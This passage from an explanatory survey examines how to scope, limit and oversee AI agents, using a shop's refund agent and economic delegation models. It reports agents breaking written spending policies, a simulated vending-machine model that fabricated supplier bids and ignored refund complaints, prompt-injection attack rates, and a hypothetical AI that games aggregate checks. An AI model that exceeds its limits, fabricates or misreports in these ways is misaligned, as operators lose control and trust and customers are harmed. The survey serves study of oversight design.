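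A second formula reduces the capability score for violations, multiplying it by e^(−β × *S*), where *S* is the total severity of the violations and β sets how heavily they count. An agent with a capability score of 0.8 and two violations of severity 0.5 each would score 0.29 if β were 1, but 0.72 if β were 0.1. The theory does not specify β, so evaluators can compare scores only if they use the same β and severity scale. Breaking an inviolable limit reduces the score to zero.

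Any permitted action has a severity of zero, so this discount would not lower the score of an agent that pestered customers within its permissions. Ferreira measures such behaviour separately: how often an agent acts when it should have held back, how often it fails to act when it should have, and how much its timing burdens people. A shop deciding whether to grant an agent initiative would learn more from these measures than from the overall score. He reports no empirical results, and notes that most existing benchmarks start by giving the agent a task, so they cannot test whether it should have started one.

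### How people respond to unrequested help

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) studied how people talk to an agent that starts the conversation. Over 14 days, 12 graduate students had 336 conversations with PITCH, a coaching agent that asked about their plans each morning and followed up on them each evening. The students often accepted its suggestions or negotiated over them, and they corrected its assumptions. At times they resisted or stopped engaging. The paper attributes breakdowns in the conversations to the agent being rigid, taking its turn too early and promising more than it could deliver.

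The sample was small, and the study cannot show how the students would have treated an agent that waited for them, because both versions of PITCH started the check-ins. It does suggest that people can welcome an agent's initiative in general and still object to how the agent uses it.

Timing seems to matter a good deal. Horvitz recorded how long several LookOut users spent on an email before they wanted help with scheduling. The delay grew with the length of the message, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long ones. Ferreira cites later experiments by Iqbal and Bailey in which holding notifications until a break between tasks could reduce frustration and speed up people's reactions.

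### Answering for an action that nobody requested

When a customer complains and the agent pays her, the shop can cite the complaint to explain why the agent opened that case on that day. If the agent opened the case on its own, the shop can cite only the standing permission it gave the agent. That permission must therefore state what the agent may look for, what it may do about what it finds, and how sure it must be before acting.

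With a threshold of 0.9, the shop accepts in advance that up to one in ten of the refunds made at that level will not be due. If the records include the agent's estimate for each case, an auditor can tell these errors from a refund the agent paid at 0.6, below the threshold. When the agent followed the rule but the refund was not due, whoever chose the threshold has to justify the error.

When an agent may start actions itself, the shop must also explain why the agent did not act. Nobody would expect an agent that only handles complaints to account for customers who never complained. But once the shop has told it to find late parcels, a customer whose parcel it missed can ask why her neighbour received €45 and she did not. To answer her, the shop needs a record of the cases the agent considered and left alone, which is one of Ferreira's design requirements.

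After one of the 1997 debates, Shneiderman found that almost all the pictures a colleague had taken with his autofocus camera were blurred, because the colleague had not known which part of the frame the camera focused on. Shneiderman divided the responsibility between himself, for poor instructions, the colleague who used the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. In that case a person had still pressed the shutter, but when a proactive agent acts, there may be nobody who started the action, so only the people who configured or built the agent are left to hold responsible.

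### Is initiative harmless where permissions are narrow?

Horvitz's rule partly supports the view that an agent with few powers can safely decide for itself when to use them. If a wrong action loses 0.1 and a right one gains 1, the probability threshold for acting falls to about 0.09, and an agent may reasonably act on weak evidence that the user wants the action. Letizia and LookOut fit this description, since the user could ignore a page Letizia suggested or discard an appointment LookOut drafted.

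However, a permission usually limits what an agent can do in one action, while initiative affects how many actions it takes, when, and for whom. If the refund agent found 200 late parcels in a day and paid €45 for each, every payment would be far below €200 and the €9,000 total would be within the daily limit, but only €1,000 would remain for the 600 customers who had complained. Kaur and colleagues make the related criticism that existing agent systems often control autonomy through permissions and tool access but do not manage the strength of an agent's commitment.

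Permissions also rarely limit how much of people's attention an agent takes up. PITCH's only role was to talk, and the students still sometimes resisted it. An agent that may only send messages can still annoy thousands of customers, and it cannot undo the effect of a mistaken refund promise once they have read it.

An agent that starts work by itself must also monitor for reasons to start. Letizia analysed and stored every page its user visited, although it used them only to make suggestions. Ferreira warns that continuous attention can become surveillance, and that a principal cannot consent on behalf of other people whose information the agent picks up. To start work by itself, the refund agent would have to search every customer's delivery records instead of opening only those of customers who complain.

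Narrow permissions therefore make initiative safer only where the total cost of the actions is low and the agent needs to observe little. In other cases, the actions that an agent starts need their own limits. The shop could reserve €1,000 of the daily budget for refunds that the agent starts, enough for 22 late parcels, and keep the other €9,000 for customers who complain.

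## How is an agent's decision scope described and limited?

A spending limit restricts only some of the refund agent's decisions. For any complaint below €200, the agent still decides whether to believe the customer, how much to pay and what to say. A description of its decision scope therefore has to cover both the actions it can take and the discretion its instructions leave it.

### Action space and discretion

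IMDA describes an action space by the systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. The narrowest action space is a sandbox, isolated from everything else. Internal systems, such as the shop's order database, belong to the organisation, and external systems, such as a courier's or payment provider's, belong to someone else. In each system, the agent may be able to only read or also write, which means changing or adding something. The refund agent reads orders and tracking records, and it writes payments and emails. An agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing is harder to describe, because it can do almost anything a person could do at the same computer.

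IMDA counts both discretion and human involvement as parts of autonomy, but they can vary separately. A shop could give its agent a table that fixes the refund for every type of complaint, or tell it to settle complaints reasonably. The agent's tools, its limits and the manager's role would be the same in both cases, but the second instruction would leave the agent far more to decide.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) write in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that teams often leave such choices scattered across prompts and software settings. They propose a written policy that sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, even if told to. Their main example is an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital. It may compare medication lists by itself and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but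 never sign a discharge order. The shop's policy could let the agent settle cases up to €200, have it recommend a decision on larger ones, and forbid it to change a customer's bank details.

### Which features of a task should widen or narrow the scope

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Seven of them affect how easily someone can later answer for the result: criticality, reversibility, verifiability, subjectivity, uncertainty, duration and contextuality.

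Criticality is the severity of the consequences if the task goes wrong. An agent that sorts complaints by topic can have a wide scope, since a mistake wastes a few minutes, while one that adjusts medication needs a narrow scope. Reversibility matters separately. An agent might draft emails freely but send only certain messages, because sending is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues combine the two attributes when they discuss permissions. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, it should receive access only when needed and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate.

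Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. The shop can check a refund for a late parcel against the courier's records, which is a reason to give the agent wider scope over such refunds. It cannot easily check whether a vase broke in transit or after delivery. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task that is hard to verify until someone can check each part. The agent could confirm the vase's purchase date and price, and a person could decide whether it broke in transit.

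Subjectivity is the extent to which a task's success depends on preference. One example is designing a compelling logo, where a person has to say what she likes and respond to several attempts. Such a task can justify giving the agent wide discretion to propose options but very little to commit to one. It may draw twenty logos, but it should not decide on its own to have one printed.

Uncertainty covers unclear inputs, a changing environment and doubt about whether the task will succeed. If the courier has recorded a parcel as delivered but the customer says it never came, the agent has less reliable information than if the parcel were recorded as being in a depot, so its scope should be narrower. Fixed checkpoints may work poorly in such cases because nobody knows in advance where the difficulty will arise. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour escalating problems as they appear.

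The authority granted to an agent at the start of a task can become outdated if the task runs long. An agent that pays a refund in ten seconds works under the shop's current policy, but one that spends three weeks negotiating with a courier over lost parcels may still be offering terms the shop has since abandoned. Long tasks therefore need permissions that expire and a fresh check of the instructions along the way.

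Contextuality is how much background information a task requires and how sensitive that information is. The refund agent needs a customer's order history to recognise repeated claims, but it does not need her card number or other customers' orders. Withholding the whole database might leave the agent unable to judge the claim, so the shop can instead limit its access to particular rows.

These attributes can conflict. A mistaken €150 refund is not very serious but is hard to recover, and Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for weighing severity against reversibility. Dayos, a Singapore software company whose practice IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request on the severity of an error, its reversibility and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.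 For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

A scheme like this depends on accurate scoring. Dayos rates requests for access as fully reversible, but this is true only of the permission itself. If the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, the company can withdraw the access but cannot undo the disclosure of what that person has already read.

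### Why an instruction is the weakest limit

The shop can enforce its €200 limit in three places. It can write the limit in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. It can run a separate program that checks each payment request before passing it on. Or it can set the limit in the payment system, so the agent's account cannot pay more.

A prompt only influences what the model does. The model interprets the instruction again in every case and may misread it or give more weight to something a customer has written. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on a prompt where a hard rule was possible "Pretty Please" enforcement.

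A prompt's effect can vary greatly with its wording and position. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on behalf of Skilder, which sells access controls. A user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200 when the limit for support staff was $500. The correct response was to pay nothing and escalate the request. Six models each made ten attempts. When the models had only hints in their tool descriptions, a refund went through in 54 of the 60 trials. When a coordinating agent passed the request to specialist agents that had the policy in their own prompts, the system responded correctly in 57 trials, but nothing in the software would have prevented the errors in the other three.

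In a simulation of Skilder's own product, which enforced the limit in code, no refund above $500 went through. The models could still make bad decisions within the limit, and in nine trials they paid $500 that the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. Only one attempted refund exceeded the cap, so the trials are weak evidence of its robustness. A stronger reason to trust the cap is that the code only compares two numbers, which leaves nothing for a model to interpret.

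Agents sometimes attempt prohibited actions even when their instructions include the complete policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks. Each model received the full written policy for the tasks, and a program blocked any action that broke it. Each model tried each task four times. Across those attempts, the program blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 model-task pairs for airlines and 72 of the 342 for retail. More recent models may follow such policies more closely, but a low rate of violations does not limit the harm a single violation can do.

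Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to follow a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the rules to the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. Violations remained partly because the models could not see some of the company data the rules referred to. The refund agent would have the same problem with an instruction to stop at €10,000 a day if it handled each complaint in a separate session and never saw the running total.

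Models can also differ in how reliably they follow the same written limit. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of AI assistance in responding to computer security incidents, found that models from different providers broke an identical written policy at different rates. A fixed check applied afterwards brought the rates close to zero. If the shop relied on its prompt to enforce the €200 limit, changing its model supplier could lead to more breaches even if the prompt stayed the same.

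### Rules outside the model and permissions in connected systems

In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a program outside the model intercepts the agent's proposed action, collects the relevant facts and tests them against written rules. It then either runs the action or blocks it and returns the reason, so that the agent can try something else. The facts include what the agent has read and who has approved what. For example, the program can allow an email that draws on a public document, but block the same email if it draws on both a confidential file and text from an untrusted source. With these checks in place, the agents' average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

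*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a rule must give the same verdict for the same inputs, because otherwise an auditor could not verify the log. It also argues that the rule must account for the steps the agent has already completed. Many company rules concern procedure, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing her order. *PolicyGuide* (2026) analysed the policies used in a customer-service test and found that 67.4% of the airline requirements and nearly all the retail ones were procedural. A check that looks only at one payment would miss breaches of these requirements.

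Stettler and colleagues tested a rule that set the order of an agent's steps after a service outage. The agent had to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit, and it could pay a refund only if the customer declined both offers. When agents in the simplest arrangement had access to the policy but nothing enforced it, they paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. Adding an external check eliminated early payments and raised the number of trials in which they completed the whole task correctly from 20 to 27. In the simulation of Skilder's product, enforcement also eliminated early payments, but the number of completed tasks fell from 25 to 24, and some models did not recover after the check blocked a payment.

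An external check covers only the requests that pass through it. If the refund agent also had a browser logged in to the payment provider's website, it could pay a customer there without the request passing through the program. A limit on the payment account itself would still apply. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, propose a related division of authority, in which the data's owner sets the maximum authority any agent may have and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow it. In the shop, the finance department could set a €200 ceiling on the payment account, and the head of customer service could lower the agent's limit to €100 but not raise it to €300, so each limit would have a known owner.

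IMDA gives a similar example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A protected part of the hardware checks every action against these limits.

Hard limits that are too coarse also block legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested rules against attacks in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads. When the only defence was a reminder of the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. A strict rule that barred the agent from any consequential action once it had read untrusted text reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but reduced completed tasks to 33.2%. Under a finer rule, based on whether the user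 had requested each action, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. The strict rule would be useless for the refund agent, because every complaint is untrusted text and the agent could never pay a refund after reading one.

### Limits on one action and limits on the total

The €200 limit caps the cost of one error. With 600 complaints a day, an error that affects every case could cost the shop €120,000 daily. The daily limit reduces this to €10,000, so the agent has to stop after 50 refunds of €200. If complaints arrived evenly around the clock and a fault made the agent pay the maximum every time, it would reach the daily limit in two hours. The remaining 550 customers would get nothing that day unless somebody stepped in. That may be the right outcome for the shop, but it shifts some of the harm to people with valid claims.

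How the shop counts payments also matters. Its limit applies to each case, so the check has to add up all the payments made on a complaint. If it covered only single payments, the agent could settle a €350 complaint with two payments of €175 and no manager would see it. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent could pay €10,000 just before and another €10,000 just after. A fault that nobody noticed for 30 days could cost €300,000 without breaking either limit.

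*AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for payments by AI agents, deals with several of these problems. It checks the size of the payment, then rolling totals for the day, week and month, and reserves the money as part of the check. Suppose the agent has already paid €9,800 and two copies of it each request €150 at once. Each request alone would bring the total to €9,950, which is within the limit, so both would pass separate checks and the shop would pay out €10,100. If the first request reserves its €150, the second fails.

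When several policies apply to the same agent, however, *AESP* allows a payment if any one of them permits it. A temporary policy for a busy week, with a limit of €500, would therefore override the usual €200 limit. *AESP* compensates by requiring a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, by contrast, a single rule against an action blocks it. With either method, the shop can tell what limit actually applies only if it knows how its rules combine.

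### Harm within the limits

Both of the shop's limits apply to money going out, so neither can detect when a customer receives too little. Suppose that 100 of the day's 600 complaints come from people writing in a second language, and that their claims are as valid as everyone else's. The agent pays 400 of the other 500, or 80%, but only 50 of these 100, because it finds their accounts less convincing. At the same 80% rate, it would have paid 80 of them, so 30 people a day lose a refund because of how they write. Refunds average €20, so the agent spends €9,000, and no payment comes near €200. The unfairness makes its spending look better, because equal treatment would have cost €600 more.

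IMDA lists biased or unfair actions among the main risks of agents, for example in choosing suppliers, awarding grants or hiring. The bias can be invisible in any single case because each refusal may come with a plausible reason, so someone has to compare similar complaints from different groups to find it.

An agent can also break the law without spending anything, by wrongly refusing a customer's request. The CMA reminds British businesses that customers have statutory rights when goods are faulty or, for some purchases, when they change their mind. It advises businesses to have an experienced person regularly check whether the agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. Because a spending limit doesn't restrict refusals, the shop could add a limit that does, for instance that the agent must send a claim about a faulty product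 to a person before rejecting it.

### How a vague goal widens discretion

Changing an agent's goal can change what it does even if its permissions stay the same. With the same tools and the same two spending limits, the refund agent may pay €180 to anyone who complains angrily enough if the shop tells it to keep customers happy. If the shop instead tells it to reduce the cost of refunds, it may ask for so many photographs that people give up.

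Giving an agent a number to maximise does not tell it which ways of raising that number are acceptable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a simulation in which the model ran a vending machine business for a year with profit as its goal. It finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A simulation cannot show how the model would treat a real company's customers.

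Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between giving an agent a narrow task with strict specifications and letting it break down an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. The more open form needs a more carefully stated goal. Arora and colleagues propose that the principal write down what counts as success and when the agent must stop, such as after a number of attempts, at a deadline or when it is too uncertain. Their hospital agent, for example, must give up control if patient data is still missing after two hours. They point out that letting an agent keep trying is a decision, which people often make by not specifying when it should stop. The shop could tell its agent to ask for evidence at most twice and then pass the case to the manager.

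Before any of this, it is useful to ask whether the task needs an agent at all. This question is part of Arora and colleagues' method, which they have not yet tested on a working system. In their second example, they reject an agent for reviewing program code, partly because people can list most of the steps in advance. The same may be true of refunds for late parcels. If the shop can write down the whole procedure, an ordinary program can follow it and there is no discretion to limit.

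But some policies are too fuzzy for a fixed rule, as *From Alignment to Access Control* points out. One example is a policy against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. "Treat customers fairly" is similar. The shop can turn parts of it into hard rules, including the 60-day returns period, but the rest has to stay in the prompt for the model to interpret. Editing that sentence can change the agent's decisions as much as raising its spending limit, so the shop should record who made each edit, when and why.

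## How much discretion should a principal grant?

The shop set its refund agent's limit at €200 a case, but it could have chosen €100 or €300. Economists have a theory of how to choose such limits. They developed it for managers and employees, so "agent" in their papers usually means a person, and not all their results apply to software.

### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when someone hands a task to an agent who has different aims and knows things that she does not. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm entering a new market. The local manager knows best how much to invest there, but he may want to run a larger operation and so propose more than headquarters would think sensible.

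One remedy is pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the standard theory, in which pay both rewards productive work and divides risk. These two purposes conflict because strong rewards for results also expose a cautious employee to bad luck.

An AI agent has no wage to adjust and nothing to lose from a penalty. The principal can still review its decisions or limit them in advance.

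### Formal and real authority

Reviewing an agent's proposals may give a principal less control than she expects. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with the right to decide can lack effective control when she knows less than the person making the proposal.

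Suppose a customer claims €350 for a damaged table and the refund agent recommends paying €300. The agent has processed the photographs, the order history and the courier's report, while the manager has only seen the recommendation. He may overrule it, but without looking into the case he would probably make a worse guess. If the agent's recommendations are usually reasonable, he does best to approve them. The agent then has real authority over large refunds, although the manager has formal authority.

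The value of the manager's right to overrule the agent depends on how many cases he investigates. Suppose the best settlement of a large case is worth €100 to the shop and the agent's proposal is worth €80 on average. If the manager investigates 10% of cases, finds the best settlement in each and approves the rest unread, the average is 0.1 × €100 + 0.9 × €80 = €82. Before subtracting the cost of his time, his right to overrule adds €2 a case. It would add €10 if he investigated half the cases.

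The agent can also gain real authority by deciding what the manager sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that this can happen when an AI system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still approve every decision. For example, a manager offered only refunds of €300 and €320 may never consider sending a new table.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that an employee whose boss cannot overrule him has more reason to find out which option is best. This argument is weaker for the refund agent, which has no career or perks at stake, so the shop probably loses little by keeping the right to overrule it. But that right will not achieve much unless someone has time to investigate.

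### Delegation sets

Limits set in advance do not require anyone to review individual cases. Bengt Holmstrom's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980) began the study of how a principal should choose them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal cannot tie payments to the outcome. She commits to a set of permitted decisions, called the delegation set, and the agent picks the one he likes best. The refund agent's delegation set is every refund from €0 to €200.

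*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar "delegation envelope" for AI agents. An agent may act alone only if the action passes four tests, which concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The envelope describes what kind of boundary to draw, while the economic model addresses how much discretion to allow within it.

### The standard model

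Let *θ* be the right action, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows *θ*, but it prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and *θ*, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Suppose the right refund for a complaint about damaged furniture at the shop is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €200. An action of 1 then means a €200 refund, and a bias of 0.1 means the agent prefers to refund €20 more than the right amount.

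If the agent chooses freely, it is always wrong by *b*, and the principal loses *b*². If she instead fixes one action for every case, her best choice is 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

She can also let the agent choose freely up to a cap, *c*. The agent then takes its preferred action, *θ* + *b*, unless that is above *c*, in which case it takes *c*. The cap therefore affects every case in which *θ* is above *c* − *b*. All these cases get the same action, and under squared loss the best single action for a group of cases is the average of their right actions. Since *θ* is spread evenly between *c* − *b* and 1 in this group, the average is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Moving the cap slightly also changes which cases belong to the group, but those at its edge get almost the same action either way. The best cap therefore satisfies

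*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2

which gives

*c* = 1 − *b*

With this cap, the agent follows its own preference in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases, and each costs *b*². In the other 2*b*, the error ranges evenly from *b* too much to *b* too little, so its average square is *b*²/3. The expected loss is

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

| Bias | Best cap | Cases the cap affects | Loss with the cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with a fixed action |
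|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

Discretion should shrink as the agent's preferences diverge from the principal's. An agent that overpays by €20 hardly needs a limit, since the best cap, €180, reduces the loss by only 13%. If the agent overpays by €80, letting it choose freely is worse than paying everyone €100, but a cap of €120 is slightly better than either. If it overpays by €100, it wants to pay at least €100 in every case, so under a €100 cap it always pays exactly €100 and has no discretion.

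*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. It proves that, for biases up to 1/2, the principal cannot do better by choosing a more complicated set of permitted actions or by offering the agent several sets to choose from.

### What carries over to AI agents

Baum and colleagues use the terms "principal" and "agent" but reject the assumption that an AI agent has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives. They focus instead on misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that an agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what the principal specified. Tomašev and colleagues also think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, though an agent can still exploit loopholes in a badly stated goal. They expect hidden agendas to become more common once many agents act for different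 people and organisations.

The cap calculation withstands this objection because it does not depend on why the agent deviates. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI system's "preferences" may be only shorthand for coherent behaviour. The best cap would be the same whether the refund agent overpays because its training rewarded pleasing people or because its prompt is vague, as long as it overpays by a stable amount.

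The assumption that the agent knows *θ* is harder to defend. Suppose an agent has no bias but estimates *θ* with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3, or €60 in the furniture example, and acts on its estimates without adjustment. Its expected loss is 0.3², or 0.09, so the shop would do better to pay everyone €100.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs an agent's alignment together with its accuracy and its "reach", the range of actions and problems open to it. The paper proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if alignment is nearly perfect. But delegating one kind of decision can be reasonable even when the agent is significantly misaligned, provided it is accurate enough or can do enough that the principal cannot.

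Reach matters because an agent can change which problems arise, whereas in the standard model *θ* has the same distribution whoever decides. If customers learn that the refund agent accepts almost any claim about a broken table, the shop will probably receive more such claims, and a limit based on last year's complaints will be too generous.

### When the bias is unknown or changes

Herrmann and colleagues object that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. If she has only a rough idea of it, Bergemann and colleagues find that the best cap is

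*c* = 1 − √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance describe her beliefs about the bias. The formula holds if no possible bias is larger than the resulting cap. Suppose she thinks that 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely. The mean is 0.25 and the variance 0.0225, so the cap is about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a bias known to be 0.25. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to grant less discretion, even if the expected bias stays the same. Mateescu reaches a similar view without the mathematics, arguing that limits should keep an agent's authority in proportion to what its user understands.

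Asking the agent about its bias does not help in this model, since an agent with a bias of 0.4 would gain by claiming 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Under that assumption, tests of capability help if more capable agents are less biased, because the principal can safely give a higher cap to those that pass harder tests. If more capable agents are more biased, she does just as well by giving every agent the same cap.

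These results all assume that any bias is upward. A cap, like the shop's spending limits, does not stop an agent from paying too little. If a bias of size *b* is equally likely to go in either direction, the best range of permitted actions runs from *b* to 1 − *b*. The floor does not hurt the principal if the agent turns out to overpay, because such an agent never wants to go below *b*. Her expected loss is the same as when she knows the direction.

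Drift can make a good cap harmful. Suppose the shop sets a cap of 0.9 for an agent with a bias of 0.1, and a model update raises the bias to 0.4. The expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.102, which is worse than the 0.083 from a fixed action. Setting the cap too low does less harm. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.027. A shop unsure how an update has affected its agent should probably lower the cap until it has checked.

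The bias may also vary by task. Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.1 on scratched furniture and 0.4 on broken furniture, and the shop receives equal numbers of each. With one cap for both, the best expected loss is 0.047. Separate caps of 0.9 and 0.6 reduce it to 0.042. The improvement is modest, and it requires the shop to know the type of complaint before the agent decides.

The smooth relationship between bias and discretion depends on the principal knowing how often each value of *θ* occurs. In a model by He and colleagues, she does not know this and wants to minimise her worst-case loss. If she must choose one fixed set of permitted actions, she should grant full discretion (any action from 0 to 1) up to a bias of 1/2, and none (only the action 1/2) above that. A cap no longer helps, because any rule that responds to the agent's information exposes her to the agent's full bias for some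 value of *θ*.

The principal can do better by choosing the limits at random. At a bias of 1/2, He and colleagues give an example in which she imposes the action 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose between 1/2 and 1. The worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. If she knows only the largest possible bias, the best random rule is the one designed for that maximum. But the shop would have trouble defending any such rule, because two customers with identical broken tables could receive different refunds by chance. The model doesn't account for the difficulty of explaining this to them.

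### What monitoring adds

Suppose the principal checks a random half of the agent's decisions, learns *θ* in each case and corrects the action at no cost. This halves the expected loss. With the best cap, it saves about 0.004 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.037 at a bias of 0.4, so checks are worth nearly nine times as much for the more biased agent. In practice, checks cost money. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) models a principal who can pay to verify the agent's proposal, inspect alternatives as well, or search without the agent. Earlier work assumed that the agent reported its proposal's value truthfully. Paying for verification also gives a manager with formal authority some real authority.

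Checks can also measure the bias, but the result depends on which cases the shop checks. Every refund below the cap is too high by exactly *b*. If the cap is set at its best level, some refunds at the cap are too high and others too low, and the errors average zero, so a shop that checked only its largest furniture refunds would conclude that the agent had no bias.

Checking totals can be equally misleading. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a medical AI that may be trying either to help or to do harm. Doctors know that 40% of patients need a treatment, and they give the AI a new attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the report agrees with what the doctors know. But perhaps everyone in the smaller group needs treatment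 and nobody in the larger group does. Doctors who believed the report would then treat only patients who don't need it and miss all those who do. Similarly, the shop could find that its agent approves the usual share of complaints without learning whether it approves the right ones.

Fudenberg and Liang's safeguard limits how many cases the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives an attribute that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. The principal doesn't need to estimate the bias to use this kind of limit, so it may suit an agent that the principal has little reason to trust. But it also restricts how much good a helpful AI can do.

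Correcting a decision afterwards is also costly. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can step in later at a cost. The principal will step in only when the mistake costs more than the correction. If recovering a refund costs the shop €40 in staff time and goodwill, the shop won't recover a €20 overpayment even if it finds one. Checking such refunds is still worthwhile if the shop uses the results to lower the cap or rewrite the agent's instructions.

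## What kind of oversight fits what kind of delegation?

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions, and designers can combine four forms of oversight. With approval of each action, the agent waits until someone agrees, as the refund agent does when a case exceeds €200. With monitoring, the agent carries on unless someone watching interrupts it. Rules set beforehand fix what the agent may do and when it must hand over a case, so nobody needs to be present when it acts. In a review afterwards, someone examines what the agent did, corrects what can still be corrected and changes the rules. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop".

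Approval can stop any single mistake, but it takes a person's time for every action and makes the customer wait. Monitoring can limit harm only if it builds up more slowly than people react. A fault that made the refund agent pay €200 on every complaint would use up the daily limit in two hours, but someone who noticed after 24 minutes could stop it at €2,000. The same person would probably miss a €90 refund that should have been €180, because nothing on the screen looks odd. Rules take almost no work per case but cover only what their author thought of. A review can find patterns that no single case shows, but only after the agent has paid the money.

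### The five functions of a supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, also studied what people still do once a computer runs a system such as a power station. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe this work as a repeating cycle of five functions. They called the second "instructing" the computer, and Sheridan later called it teaching.

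| Function | What it involves at the shop | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide which complaints the agent may settle | Rules set beforehand |
| Teach | Put the returns policy and limits into its instructions and the payment system | Rules set beforehand |
| Monitor | Watch refunds on a live screen | Monitoring |
| Intervene | Stop the agent, or decide a €350 case | Monitoring or approval |
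| Learn | Read a sample on Friday and change the plan | Review afterwards |

The functions run at different speeds. A supervisor makes small adjustments almost immediately while monitoring, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and takes longest to revise the plan based on experience. Someone at the shop might halt the agent in the afternoon and correct its copy of the returns policy by evening, but take a month to conclude that it should not handle furniture.

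Monitoring is the weak point of the cycle. Baum and colleagues argue that the more of a process people automate, the less they can watch it without losing the benefit of automation, and that their attention drifts over time. The supervisor then has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

Tomašev and colleagues want oversight to vary with the task. They draw on contingency theory, a school of organisation research which holds that no single structure is always best. Approval is worthwhile for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. Continuous monitoring suits a process in which harm shows quickly and a stop button can limit it. Frequent, small and similar decisions call for rules, with periodic review if mistakes can still be corrected. Most of the refund agent's work is of this last kind, but its largest cases are not, so the shop needs more than one form of oversight.

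### Meaningful human control

Having a person in the process does not guarantee human control, especially when a system works faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, as Kozlovski notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025). The problem first came up with autonomous weapons, where critics demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

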